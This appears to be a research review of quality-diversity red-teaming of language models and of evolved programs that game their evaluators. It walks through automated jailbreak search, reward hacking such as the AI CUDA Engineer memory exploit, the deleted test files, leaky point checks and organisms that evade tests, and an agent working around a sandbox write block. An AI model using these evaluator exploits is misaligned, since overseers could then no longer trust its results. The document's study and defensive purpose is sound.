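A search that keeps only the ten highest-scoring prompts can end up with ten versions of the same attack. Suppose one kind of attack scores 0.7 early on and nine other kinds score about 0.4. Slight rewordings of the leader score between 0.6 and 0.8, so they take all ten places within a few generations. One of the other kinds might have reached 0.9 with more work, but it no longer has any descendants. The harm score can't prevent this, because ten versions of one weakness can score as high as ten separate weaknesses. The maximum score is 1.0, so once a prompt reaches it, no other kind of attack can beat that prompt.

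Reinforcement learning can make attacks less varied, as GRPO can with a model's answers. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that simply asking a language model for attacks gives varied prompts that seldom work, while training it to attack gives prompts that work but closely resemble one another.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the method that most of this work uses. MAP-Elites looks for the best solution of each kind, as follows:

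1. Choose a fitness score and a few *descriptors*, the respects in which solutions should differ. For a robot, the fitness might be speed and the descriptors height and weight.
2. Divide each descriptor into ranges or categories. Every combination is one cell of a grid, and the grid is the archive.
3. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
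4. Pick a stored candidate at random and make a mutated copy.
5. Measure the copy's descriptors and fitness, and find its cell.
6. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 4.

A candidate therefore competes only with others of the same kind. For example, a grid might have two topics, A and B, and two styles, 1 and 2. The search starts with a prompt in cell A1 that scores 0.5 and one in cell B2 that scores 0.2.

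| Mutation | Parent | Child's cell | Child's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 0.5 in A1 | A1 | 0.7 | replaces the 0.5 |
| 2 | the 0.7 in A1 | A2 | 0.3 | fills an empty cell |
| 3 | the 0.2 in B2 | B2 | 0.1 | discarded |
| 4 | the 0.3 in A2 | B2 | 0.6 | replaces the 0.2 |

After the first mutation, a search that kept only the two highest scores would have held the 0.7 and the 0.5, both from cell A1. It would then have discarded the weak prompt in A2, which led to the much better one in B2. Mouret and Clune argue that this happens often, and that the easiest way to reach a good solution for one cell may be to mutate a solution from a distant cell.

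Researchers usually summarize an archive with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cells that have an occupant, here 75%. The *QD-score* is the sum of the occupants' fitness, here 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.6. The prompt in A2 counts fully toward coverage, even if a response that scores 0.3 is harmless.

Cell B1 is still empty, and the archive doesn't show why. Mouret and Clune point out that either no candidate with that combination exists or the search has failed to find one. They add that MAP-Elites is unnecessary where a program can move through the cells directly, since it could try every cell.

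### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to apply quality diversity to attacks on language models. Their main grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play. Each iteration goes through five steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt and, separately, a destination cell. It favours destinations whose current attacks are weak.
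2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to suit the destination's risk category and once to suit its style.
3. A filter drops the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. The target responds to the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this response with the one that the cell's occupant drew. The prompt with the more harmful response stays.

Unlike the original MAP-Elites, this method chooses the cell before making the candidate prompt. The program never checks whether the prompt fits the cell, so the grid's labels record what the rewriting model was told to do. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design partly because a classifier could put prompts in the wrong cells.

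They compared responses because scoring them had drawbacks. In a variant that used scores, a new prompt replaced the old one if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave its response a higher probability of being unsafe. The archive did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting the classifier. The scores also soon reached their maximum, after which the archive hardly changed.

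After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are the share of cells with a working attack, not the share of attempts that worked. With 32 prompts per iteration, the search could make up to 64,000 attempts to fill 100 cells. Two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells, were less successful.

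A comparison of Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 specific harmful behaviours, gives a better idea of the gain in variety. In PAIR, an attacker model keeps refining a prompt for one behaviour. The same model wrote the prompts for both methods. Llama Guard classified 66 Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, covering 41 behaviours, and 14 PAIR prompts, covering 11. The benchmark's own classifier counted 8 successful prompts covering 7 behaviours for Rainbow Teaming, and one prompt for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but Llama Guard counted about eight times as many of its prompts as successful.

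On average, about half of the prompts also worked on a model they had not been evolved against, but the rate depended heavily on the pair of models. Prompts evolved against Llama 3 worked on Mistral 82% of the time, while prompts evolved against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. Attacks on a well-defended model seem to carry over to weaker ones more easily than the reverse, so prompts evolved against a weak model are a poor test of a strong one.

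### Retraining on what the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the attacks to make Llama 2-chat 7B more resistant to them. They ran the search 15 times, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total, and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives. On the 300 prompts from the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics dropped by less than one percentage point.

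A new search against the repaired model still reached 39%. The 300 test prompts had come from the same method, grid and unrepaired model as the training prompts, so they mainly measured whether the model had learned to refuse attacks like those in its training. The new search could adapt to the repaired model, so 39% is the better estimate of how vulnerable it still was. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training to lower the figure, but they ran only one.

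### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang and colleagues' method, QDRT, evolves an archive but also trains the models that write the attacks, so it is only partly gradient-free. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. An attacker model receives a cell and writes a prompt for it, and judge models then score the result. The reward is

$$r(c,s,x)=p(c)\,p(s)\,h,$$

averaged over the target's responses. Here $h$ is the harm score, $p(c)$ is the probability that the response belongs to risk category $c$, and $p(s)$ is the probability that the prompt $x$ has style $s$. Suppose a prompt draws a response with a harm score of 0.9 in the right category (0.9) but has the wrong style (0.1). It earns only 0.08. A weaker attack with a harm score of 0.6 that fits the cell in both respects (0.9 each) earns 0.49.

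Four attackers, each built on the small GPT-2 model, split the styles among them. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles based on what each attacker tends to produce. The archive also serves as a training memory and stores many prompts per cell, so the attackers keep training on varied examples.

Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with two methods that train a single attacker. REINFORCE rewards the attacker only for harm, while GFlowNets trains it to produce prompts with probability proportional to their reward, which preserves some variety. They also tested Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming, a variant that stores earlier successes. Each entry in the table gives coverage followed by the QD-score, which has a maximum of 154.

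| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

QDRT leads everywhere on both measures. Its QD-score is higher because it found attacks for more cells. Its attacks were no more harmful on average than those from GFlowNets or REINFORCE. On Llama, dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm score of about 0.69 for QDRT, 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for REINFORCE. The gap to Rainbow Teaming is harder to interpret because Rainbow Teaming started from the raw set of example attacks, whereas the trained attackers learned from an improved version of it.

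Coverage could be high because of quirks in how the judge labels styles. Wang and colleagues checked this by having a model not used in training relabel them. QDRT's score on Llama fell from 102.2 to 96.2, but QDRT still led on all three targets. This is good evidence that the prompts differ in style, but it doesn't show that the responses were harmful, because the harm scores still came from the same Llama Guard model that supplied the training reward.

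### Evolving strategies

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolves attack plans and uses templates to word them. Each candidate lists a strategy, an optional second strategy, a way of disguising the text and a persona. Mutation changes one of these entries, so every candidate remains readable, and a safety team can group the attacks by the entries they share. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six disguises and six ranges of prompt length.

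With 30 candidates and up to 30 generations per model, the search filled 36 cells, or 17%. Two of the six strategies worked against GPT-4o-mini and two against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with one in common. All six worked against Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.4, the value for an ambiguous response, on every strategy. When all candidates score the same, no new candidate can replace one already in a cell, so selection stops working. Mitra therefore doesn't take the result as proof that Claude would withstand a larger search.

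These profiles are only a rough guide. The evaluator looked for typical refusal phrases, and a check of 50 responses found an error rate of about 12%. Every attack used the same vague placeholder instead of a real harmful request, so a success means that the target didn't refuse, not that it revealed anything dangerous. Mitra didn't run any other search for comparison, so it isn't clear that the archive helped.

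### Species without a grid

A fixed grid requires someone to list the kinds of attack in advance. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) avoids this by grouping similar prompts into species during the search and choosing parents by species. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, then tested how much the results depend on how the groups form.

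They compared two measures of similarity. The first compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The second uses a model to judge whether two prompts imply each other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. Under the density rule, it can join by being close to members in a crowded region, so a series of similar prompts can link two that have little in common.

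Each combination had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. Llama 3.1-8B both wrote the prompts and served as the target. Fitness was the illicit-content score from OpenAI's moderation model, with a deduction for refusals. The table shows medians across runs.

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species at the end | Mean score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no species | – | – | 0.60 |
| embeddings | leader | 89 | 0.69 |
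| embeddings | density | 55 | 0.80 |
| implication | leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| implication | density | 2 | 0.80 |

The density rule looks better than the leader rule, but the runs varied so much that the difference could be chance. The 95% interval for its advantage runs from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.32 with implication. The 50 best prompts became more alike over time in every version, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed this.

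The number of species was a poor measure of variety. Two versions reached 0.80, one with 55 species and one with 2, using very different prompts. Among candidates scoring above 0.9, the version with embeddings had 21 species spread over 20 topics. The version with implication had 70 ungrouped prompts on seven topics, and nearly half of those prompts came from a single starting prompt. In an earlier test on 3,139 stored prompts, 81% of the prompts grouped by implication were in a species whose main topic differed from their own, compared with 2% for embeddings. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, species, variety of meaning and range of topics together, because none can replace the others.

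### A filled cell may not be a failure

Ranking two methods by coverage can give the opposite order from ranking them by failures. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 625 cells, with one descriptor for how indirect a request is and another for how much authority the prompt claims. Each method had 15,000 queries. Two judge models scored harm from 0 to 1, and a cell counted as a failure if its score was above 0.5. In TAP, one of the baselines, an attacker model explores a branching tree of rewrites.

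| Method | Llama-3-8B: filled / failures | GPT-OSS-20B: filled / failures | GPT-5-Mini: filled / failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 / 30 | 5 / 3 | 56 / 0 |
| TAP | 261 / 255 | 160 / 68 | 188 / 0 |
| PAIR | 384 / 291 | 395 / 73 | 366 / 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 / 370 | 227 / 146 | 452 / 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failures. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid, its highest coverage on any model, but found no failures. That result depends on the failure threshold. Scores on GPT-5-Mini averaged 0.47 and peaked at exactly 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.4, well over half of the filled cells would have counted as failures.

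A judge's errors can also produce apparent failures. Suppose the target is perfectly safe, the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and the search tries 50 prompts in each of 100 cells. If the errors are independent, each cell has a $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%, chance of at least one false success, so the final archive would show about 64 successful attacks on a safe model. MAP-Elites makes this worse because a real attack can't replace a false success that already has the maximum score, and the false success's descendants may carry the same misleading feature into other cells. The prompt that Wahi's optimizer filled with keywords the judge scored highly spread for the same reason.

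*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often judges make such mistakes, using 6,642 responses that people had labelled. When half the responses were harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, several common judges did little better. One was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and on 58% of Gemma-27B's. In one comparison, an attack that sampled many responses and kept any that a judge flagged had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

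These figures come from difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Samvelyan and colleagues drew 100 responses at random from their archives and found that GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But archives also consist of responses that a judge scored highly, so the figures from the difficult cases are relevant to them too.

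Adding judges has limited benefit because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, much as reward models in an ensemble can share a bias. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour before counting a success. A standard MAP-Elites archive is badly suited to this because it keeps only one prompt per cell.

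Checking the successful attacks after the search also has limits. *REPRO* (2026), an evolutionary attack method, reports a 100% success rate. Its judge, Qwen3-8B, scored the candidates, determined when the search stopped and produced the reported figure. A second scoring of attacks on five of the 36 targets found no false positives, but the paper still describes its results as specific to that judge, because the search had selected the attacks that the judge accepted. It lists as an open question what share of the successes an independent evaluator would reject.

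### Full coverage and the worst remaining failure

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, avoided much of the judge problem by attacking process reward models, whose mistakes a program can check. These models score each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to rank answers or train other models. Shihab and Afrin started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall score. Their grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes.

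For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 such edits in 10 of the 25 cells, with a largest gain of 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of them diluted the error. Averaging the step scores allows this, because adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar u$ to a solution of $k$ steps with average $\bar r$ changes the total by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r).$$

For example, suppose a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.8. Changing the last step to a wrong answer lowers that step's score to 0.4 and the average to 0.7. Adding six harmless-looking steps that each score 0.95 then raises the average to 0.85, above the correct solution. If the overall score were the lowest step score, it would stay at 0.4. Using the minimum reduced the 44 exploits to one. On a harder set of problems, it still left 19, although the gains were small.

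Shihab and Afrin partly repaired the model by retraining it on exploits from one half of the problems, then ran a new search on the other half. The search could exploit 8 of 54 problems before the repair and between 2 and 4 afterwards, depending on the training run. The largest gain from an exploit fell from 0.333 to about 0.2, which is still more than half its original size. All the exploits used for the repair came from a single kind of edit, so the result doesn't show whether the repaired model would resist other kinds.

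It is tempting to think that repairing 96% of the cells removes 96% of the danger. Shihab and Afrin prove that this holds only for averages. Let $\rho$ be the share of repaired cells, $\varepsilon$ the largest gain still possible in any of them, and $U$ the largest gain possible elsewhere. If the repair makes no other cell worse, then the average over all cells is at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,U,$$

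but the worst case is whichever of $\varepsilon$ and $U$ is larger. With 24 of 25 cells repaired to 0.02 and the last one at 0.9, the average is at most 0.055, yet an attacker who finds the last cell still gains 0.9. No formula based on coverage alone can do better, because the one cell that the search missed may always be the worst one.

They illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose true severities they knew. Every cell the search reached counted as almost perfectly repaired.

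| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Bounding the worst case requires information about the space between the tested attacks. If no tested attack gains more than $\varepsilon$, every possible attack lies within distance $r$ of a tested one, and the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no attack can gain more than $\varepsilon+Lr$. Using this bound requires defining a distance between whole attacks and showing that every possible attack is within $r$ of a tested one. With rough values from the real archive, the bound was 0.48 unless the audit included every cell. This was more than the largest gain the search had found there, so the bound was of no practical use.

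Even when a cell is filled, the severity of the failure is uncertain, because the archive stores the strongest attack that the search found, and a much stronger one may exist.

### The descriptors decide what counts as different

An archive can show variety only in the respects that its designers chose. If two attacks exploit unrelated flaws but share a risk category and a style, they land in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the stronger one. A grid of single prompts has no cell for an attack that unfolds over several messages. *T-MAP* (2026), for instance, had to change the evaluator to apply a grid of risks and styles to agents that use tools. The new evaluator judges the whole sequence of actions, because the harm comes from what the agent does and not from any one reply.

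The opposite error is to mistake one flaw for many. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off the filter that drops near-copies, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the similarity between prompts, on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing a few effective prompts across many cells, which was possible because the categories overlapped. Someone who saw only the grid would have concluded that the search had improved.

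### What the extra variety is worth

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that MAP-Elites finds a wider variety of failures than a search for a single best attack. With the same number of queries, it found 27% more failing cells than PAIR on Llama-3-8B and twice as many on GPT-OSS-20B. A biased judge could inflate all of these counts, but it would create the difference only if it inflated the counts for MAP-Elites more. This is possible because MAP-Elites optimizes the judge's score directly.

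How much MAP-Elites gains over random or exhaustive search depends on the size of the grid. Shihab and Afrin used a grid of 25 cells and gave each search 45 evaluations per solution. MAP-Elites found exploits in 40% of the cells and a search for the single best exploit in 12%, but random edits and a systematic pass through the grid both reached 48%. With so few cells and an editing program that could target any of them, evolution added nothing, as Mouret and Clune's remark about exhaustive search would suggest. On Munshi and colleagues' grid of 625 cells, MAP-Elites found 370 failures on Llama-3-8B and random search found 30.

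Variety also did not help repair the process reward model. Retraining on random exploits, or only on the strongest ones, worked at least as well as retraining on the archive. All the exploits relied on the same kind of edit, so the model had little more to learn from a varied collection. A fairer test would use a model with several unrelated weaknesses and compare retraining on varied attacks with retraining on the same number of repetitive ones.

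An archive usefully reduces tens of thousands of attempts to a list that people can read. Samvelyan and colleagues had human experts review four archives of prompts about cyberattacks, in which the automatic judge had rated every attack successful. The experts confirmed 94% and 92% of the attacks on the two smaller models, and 80% on each of the two larger ones.

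## Evolved programs that exploit their scoring code

Red-teaming archives are hard to trust mainly because judge models often misgrade text. When the candidates are programs, the evaluator can be ordinary code that runs each program and measures the result. Keywords and a confident tone don't sway this kind of evaluator, but a running program can do things that text can't, such as delete a file, read leftover data from memory or produce numbers that a simulator can't handle. Language models now write the mutations, but researchers were already running into such exploits in the 1990s, when mutations were random.

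### Cases from before language models

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results, and published 32 of the 90 submissions. Four of these accounts show different ways that scoring can fail.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator calculated the forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, and gentler stops scored higher. Feldt expected slow progress over many generations but got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. No one could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. The fault was in the simulator, where force values above an upper limit rolled over to zero. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, which earned the controllers high scores.

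Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. His simulator worked correctly, but his score didn't measure jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some earned high scores by being tall towers that never moved. He then switched to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold, but when he watched these creatures, he saw that they still weren't jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and swung its foot into the air by toppling over.

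GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had access to its own test files. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test code gave full marks when they were missing. Other candidates therefore got perfect scores too, leaving no basis for selecting good programs over bad ones.

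Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations and wanted to keep them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, his software measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, but the organisms then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time. An organism that used them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

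In all four cases, someone noticed the exploit because a score was too good, jumped too suddenly or rose when it should have stayed flat. But a suspicious score can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's system once solved a logic problem with fewer rules than the researchers thought possible. They expected a bug in the scoring, but they tested the solution on every possible input and found no errors. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

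### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, replaces random mutation with edits by a language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe its loop:

1. The user supplies a few simple starting programs, some written advice and the code for the evaluator.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs from its population.
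3. A language model reads these parents and the advice, and writes a modified program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. Programs with high scores become possible parents for later rounds.

*ImprovEvolve* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a combination of language models with MAP-Elites, the method that keeps the best candidate of each kind.

The user decides which code may change. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve on three mathematical problems and split the code into two parts. A fixed harness held the test cases, the definition of a valid answer and the scoring rule. The language model could rewrite only the other part, typically a single function that proposed answers. A typical run lasted 15 to 24 hours and generated more than 5,000 candidates.

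For many mathematical problems, each evolved program is a method of searching for the answer. If the task is to find a network with as many links as possible and no triangles, each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best network found so far. Its score is the score of the best network it finds. One compute-heavy call to a language model can therefore produce a program that searches millions of networks with little compute. But two searches are then optimizing against the same scoring code, one over programs and one inside each program, and either can find a loophole.

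### Why written edits reach more exploits

Random changes find exploits that are simple or that raise the score gradually. In another GenProg experiment, the tests checked whether a program's output was in sorted order, and evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted.

Other exploits don't raise the score until several changes are in place. Suppose an exploit needs three specific changes to a program, and a random edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each of them. A new program then has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all three. A language model can make all three in a single edit because it was trained on similar code. If it did so in one edit out of a thousand, a run of 5,000 candidates would contain about five programs with the exploit.

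Random evolution can sometimes reach a complex result in stages, even when a stage lowers the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms evolved a difficult logical function in about half of the populations. In two cases, the path included a mutation that halved fitness. But such paths require a weakened candidate to survive long enough to produce the right offspring, while a language model can skip the intermediate stages.

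A language model also responds to information about the task. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. Without a hint, it found only modest reductions in size. When they told it what size was possible, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached that size. A model that can read the scoring code may exploit its flaws just as readily.

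### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. The system first translates the PyTorch code into a working kernel. It then shows several language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for better ones. The evaluator compares each new kernel's output with PyTorch's and times the kernel.

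The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. Its median speedup was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times across all 250. For a few operations, the reported speedup was 50 times or more. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations.

Some of these results were false. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the problem. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Halfacree describes kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar exploit among the common ones on this benchmark. It can work like this:

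1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version and stores the correct answer in memory.
2. It releases that memory without erasing it.
3. The new kernel asks for memory to hold its output and gets the same block.
4. The kernel does nothing.
5. The evaluator reads the block, finds the correct answer and passes the kernel, which has finished almost instantly.

A language model could write such a kernel by mistake, and selection would favour it because a kernel that does nothing runs fastest. The faulty kernel would also be the fastest example for the language models to learn from.

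The company's accounts differ slightly on how often this happened. Lange and colleagues write that it happened in "a small percentage of cases" and that they have fixed the evaluation code. In a statement quoted in Halfacree's 24 February update, the company refers to "a number of cases" and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologized and promised a revised paper.

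As with best-of-n sampling, even a rare exploit can affect many results. The company's archive held 30,615 kernels, or about 120 per task. If one kernel in a thousand independently exploited the correctness check, about 11% of the tasks would have at least one such kernel, and it would probably be the reported winner. A few false winners hardly change a median, so the 1.52 figure is less vulnerable than the 50-fold speedups. Lange and colleagues had checked their top kernels for accuracy and signs of exploitation before publishing, but those checks evidently weren't enough.

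### Faulty tasks as well as faulty checks

The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that fixing the memory exploit left many others. The company ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. Most of the system's large apparent advantage over Kevin-32B, a model trained for this work by reinforcement learning, came from loopholes, including false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Without the contaminated tasks, the average speedup dropped from 3.13 to 1.49. This new experiment used different language models, so the lower figure is not a correction of the February results.

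METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had earlier identified about 40 problematic tasks in the benchmark. Some produced outputs so small that rounding tolerance could hide an error. For example, if every correct output is 0.000004 and the evaluator accepts differences up to 0.00001, a kernel that always returns zero passes without doing the calculation. Other tasks had outputs that barely changed from one test to the next, or compared the kernel with needlessly slow PyTorch code.

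If the excluded tasks were the 40 that METR identified, they must have averaged a nearly tenfold speedup to raise the overall average that much. A fifth of the tasks would then have contributed more than half of the summed speedups. The evaluator may have worked as written on these tasks, so checking only the scoring code for bugs might have missed them.

### Checks that leak between their test points

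Georgiev and colleagues found similar behavior when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several, but it also exploited flaws in the problem setup, which they called a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was code that checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative.

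A small invented example shows how such a check leaks. The task is to find a function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The best valid answer is zero everywhere, with an average of 0. The evaluator tests the sign only at $x=0$, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Now consider

$$f(x)=-\sin^2(4\pi x).$$

| $x$ | Tested? | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 |
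| 0.125 | no | −1 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0 |
| 0.375 | no | −1 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0 |

The pattern repeats up to $x=1$. The function is negative almost everywhere, but it passes all five tests and has an average of −0.5, which no valid answer could reach. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives an average of −500, so the score has no limit.

A finer grid can be exploited in the same way. With 101 evenly spaced points, $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ also passes. Random test points would catch either function but could miss a narrow dip. If a function is zero except for a dip that is 0.001 wide and 1,000 deep, its average is −1, yet 100 random points all miss the dip about 90% of the time. As with untested attacks, a reliable check needs a limit on how fast the function can change between test points. The slope in the table's example reaches $4\pi$, which allows a dip of about 1.57 between points 0.25 apart, so zeros at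 the test points don't rule out negative values between them.

Unlike the memory exploit, this one improves the score gradually as the dips between the test points get deeper, so even a simple numerical search would find it. AlphaEvolve's evolved programs run this kind of search on millions of candidates at a time.

In mathematics, unlike in most tasks, a proof can cover the cases that the tests skip. One of the 67 problems asks for small sets of points, in a space based on a prime number, that contain a line in every direction. The scoring code tested AlphaEvolve's constructions on many large primes. For a construction in three dimensions, Google's Deep Think system then derived a proof that covers an infinite class of primes. Google's AlphaProof system turned that proof into a form that a computer can check, so the result no longer depends on whether the scoring code had a leak.

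### What weaker models add

Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per word read and 30 times less per word written. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was still the least expensive way to beat the published result, at a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

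Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally also used weaker ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models produce worse ideas on average but different ones, which gives selection more variety to choose from. They don't report the effect's size or frequency. The AI CUDA Engineer's developers had reported a similar benefit in February. On one matrix task, four language models together reached a speedup of 2.0, compared with 0.75 for one model alone. But the flawed evaluator may have affected that comparison, and more varied edits could also make a loophole easier to find.

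Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap models as another source of exploits. These queries caused trouble when the problem setup relied on the models' answers, because a bad answer during evaluation can give a worthless program a high score. A bad edit from a weak model does less harm, since it usually gets a low score and is discarded.

### When an agent runs the search

In AlphaEvolve, fixed software chooses the parents and records the scores. Some newer systems hand these jobs to a coding agent, which can read files, run commands and decide what to try next. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2026) tested such an agent without a protected evaluator. The task was to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor while giving correct results.

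Their full system has two safeguards against a search going wrong. A second agent periodically revises the first agent's goals and tools, following written guidance. A harness prevents both agents from accessing the evaluator and records every result. The table shows what happened when they removed either the guidance or the harness. Lower cycle counts are better.

| Version | Run | Reward hacking | Best valid result (cycles) |
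|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | best reported | no | 1,138 |
| Without the guidance | 1 | no | 2,379 |
| | 2 | no | 1,536 |
| | 3 | no | 1,407 |
| Without the harness | 1 | no | 1,167 |
| | 2 | yes | none |
| | 3 | yes | none |

Two of the three runs without the harness ended in reward hacking and produced no valid result. Zhang and colleagues don't describe what the agents did in those runs, so the paper doesn't establish that the agents tampered with the scoring. The difference could also be due to chance, since the comparison had only six runs. If two of the six were going to hack with or without the harness, there would be a one in five chance of both being in the group without it. The harness also both guards the evaluator and organizes the search, so removing it changes more than the agent's access to scores.

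The separation was also less complete in practice than the design suggests. In at least one run, the sandbox stopped the agent from writing to the official database, so the agent recorded its test results in a file in its own workspace. The supervising agent later copied the scores into the official record. The agent's instructions forbade changing the official database directly, but an agent could have changed its recorded scores by editing its own file, though nothing in the paper suggests that one did.

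### What the cases say about frequency

A single well-documented case can prove that an exploit is possible and explain how it works. The deleted test files show that a candidate can corrupt its rivals' scores, and Ofria's organisms show that selection can produce programs that behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. Engineers building a new evaluator can look for the same weaknesses.

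These cases can't show how common exploits are, because nobody counted the experiments without them. Lehman and colleagues invited stories of surprise and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They propose surveying researchers to measure how often such surprises happen. Georgiev and colleagues don't report how many of their 67 problems involved cheating.

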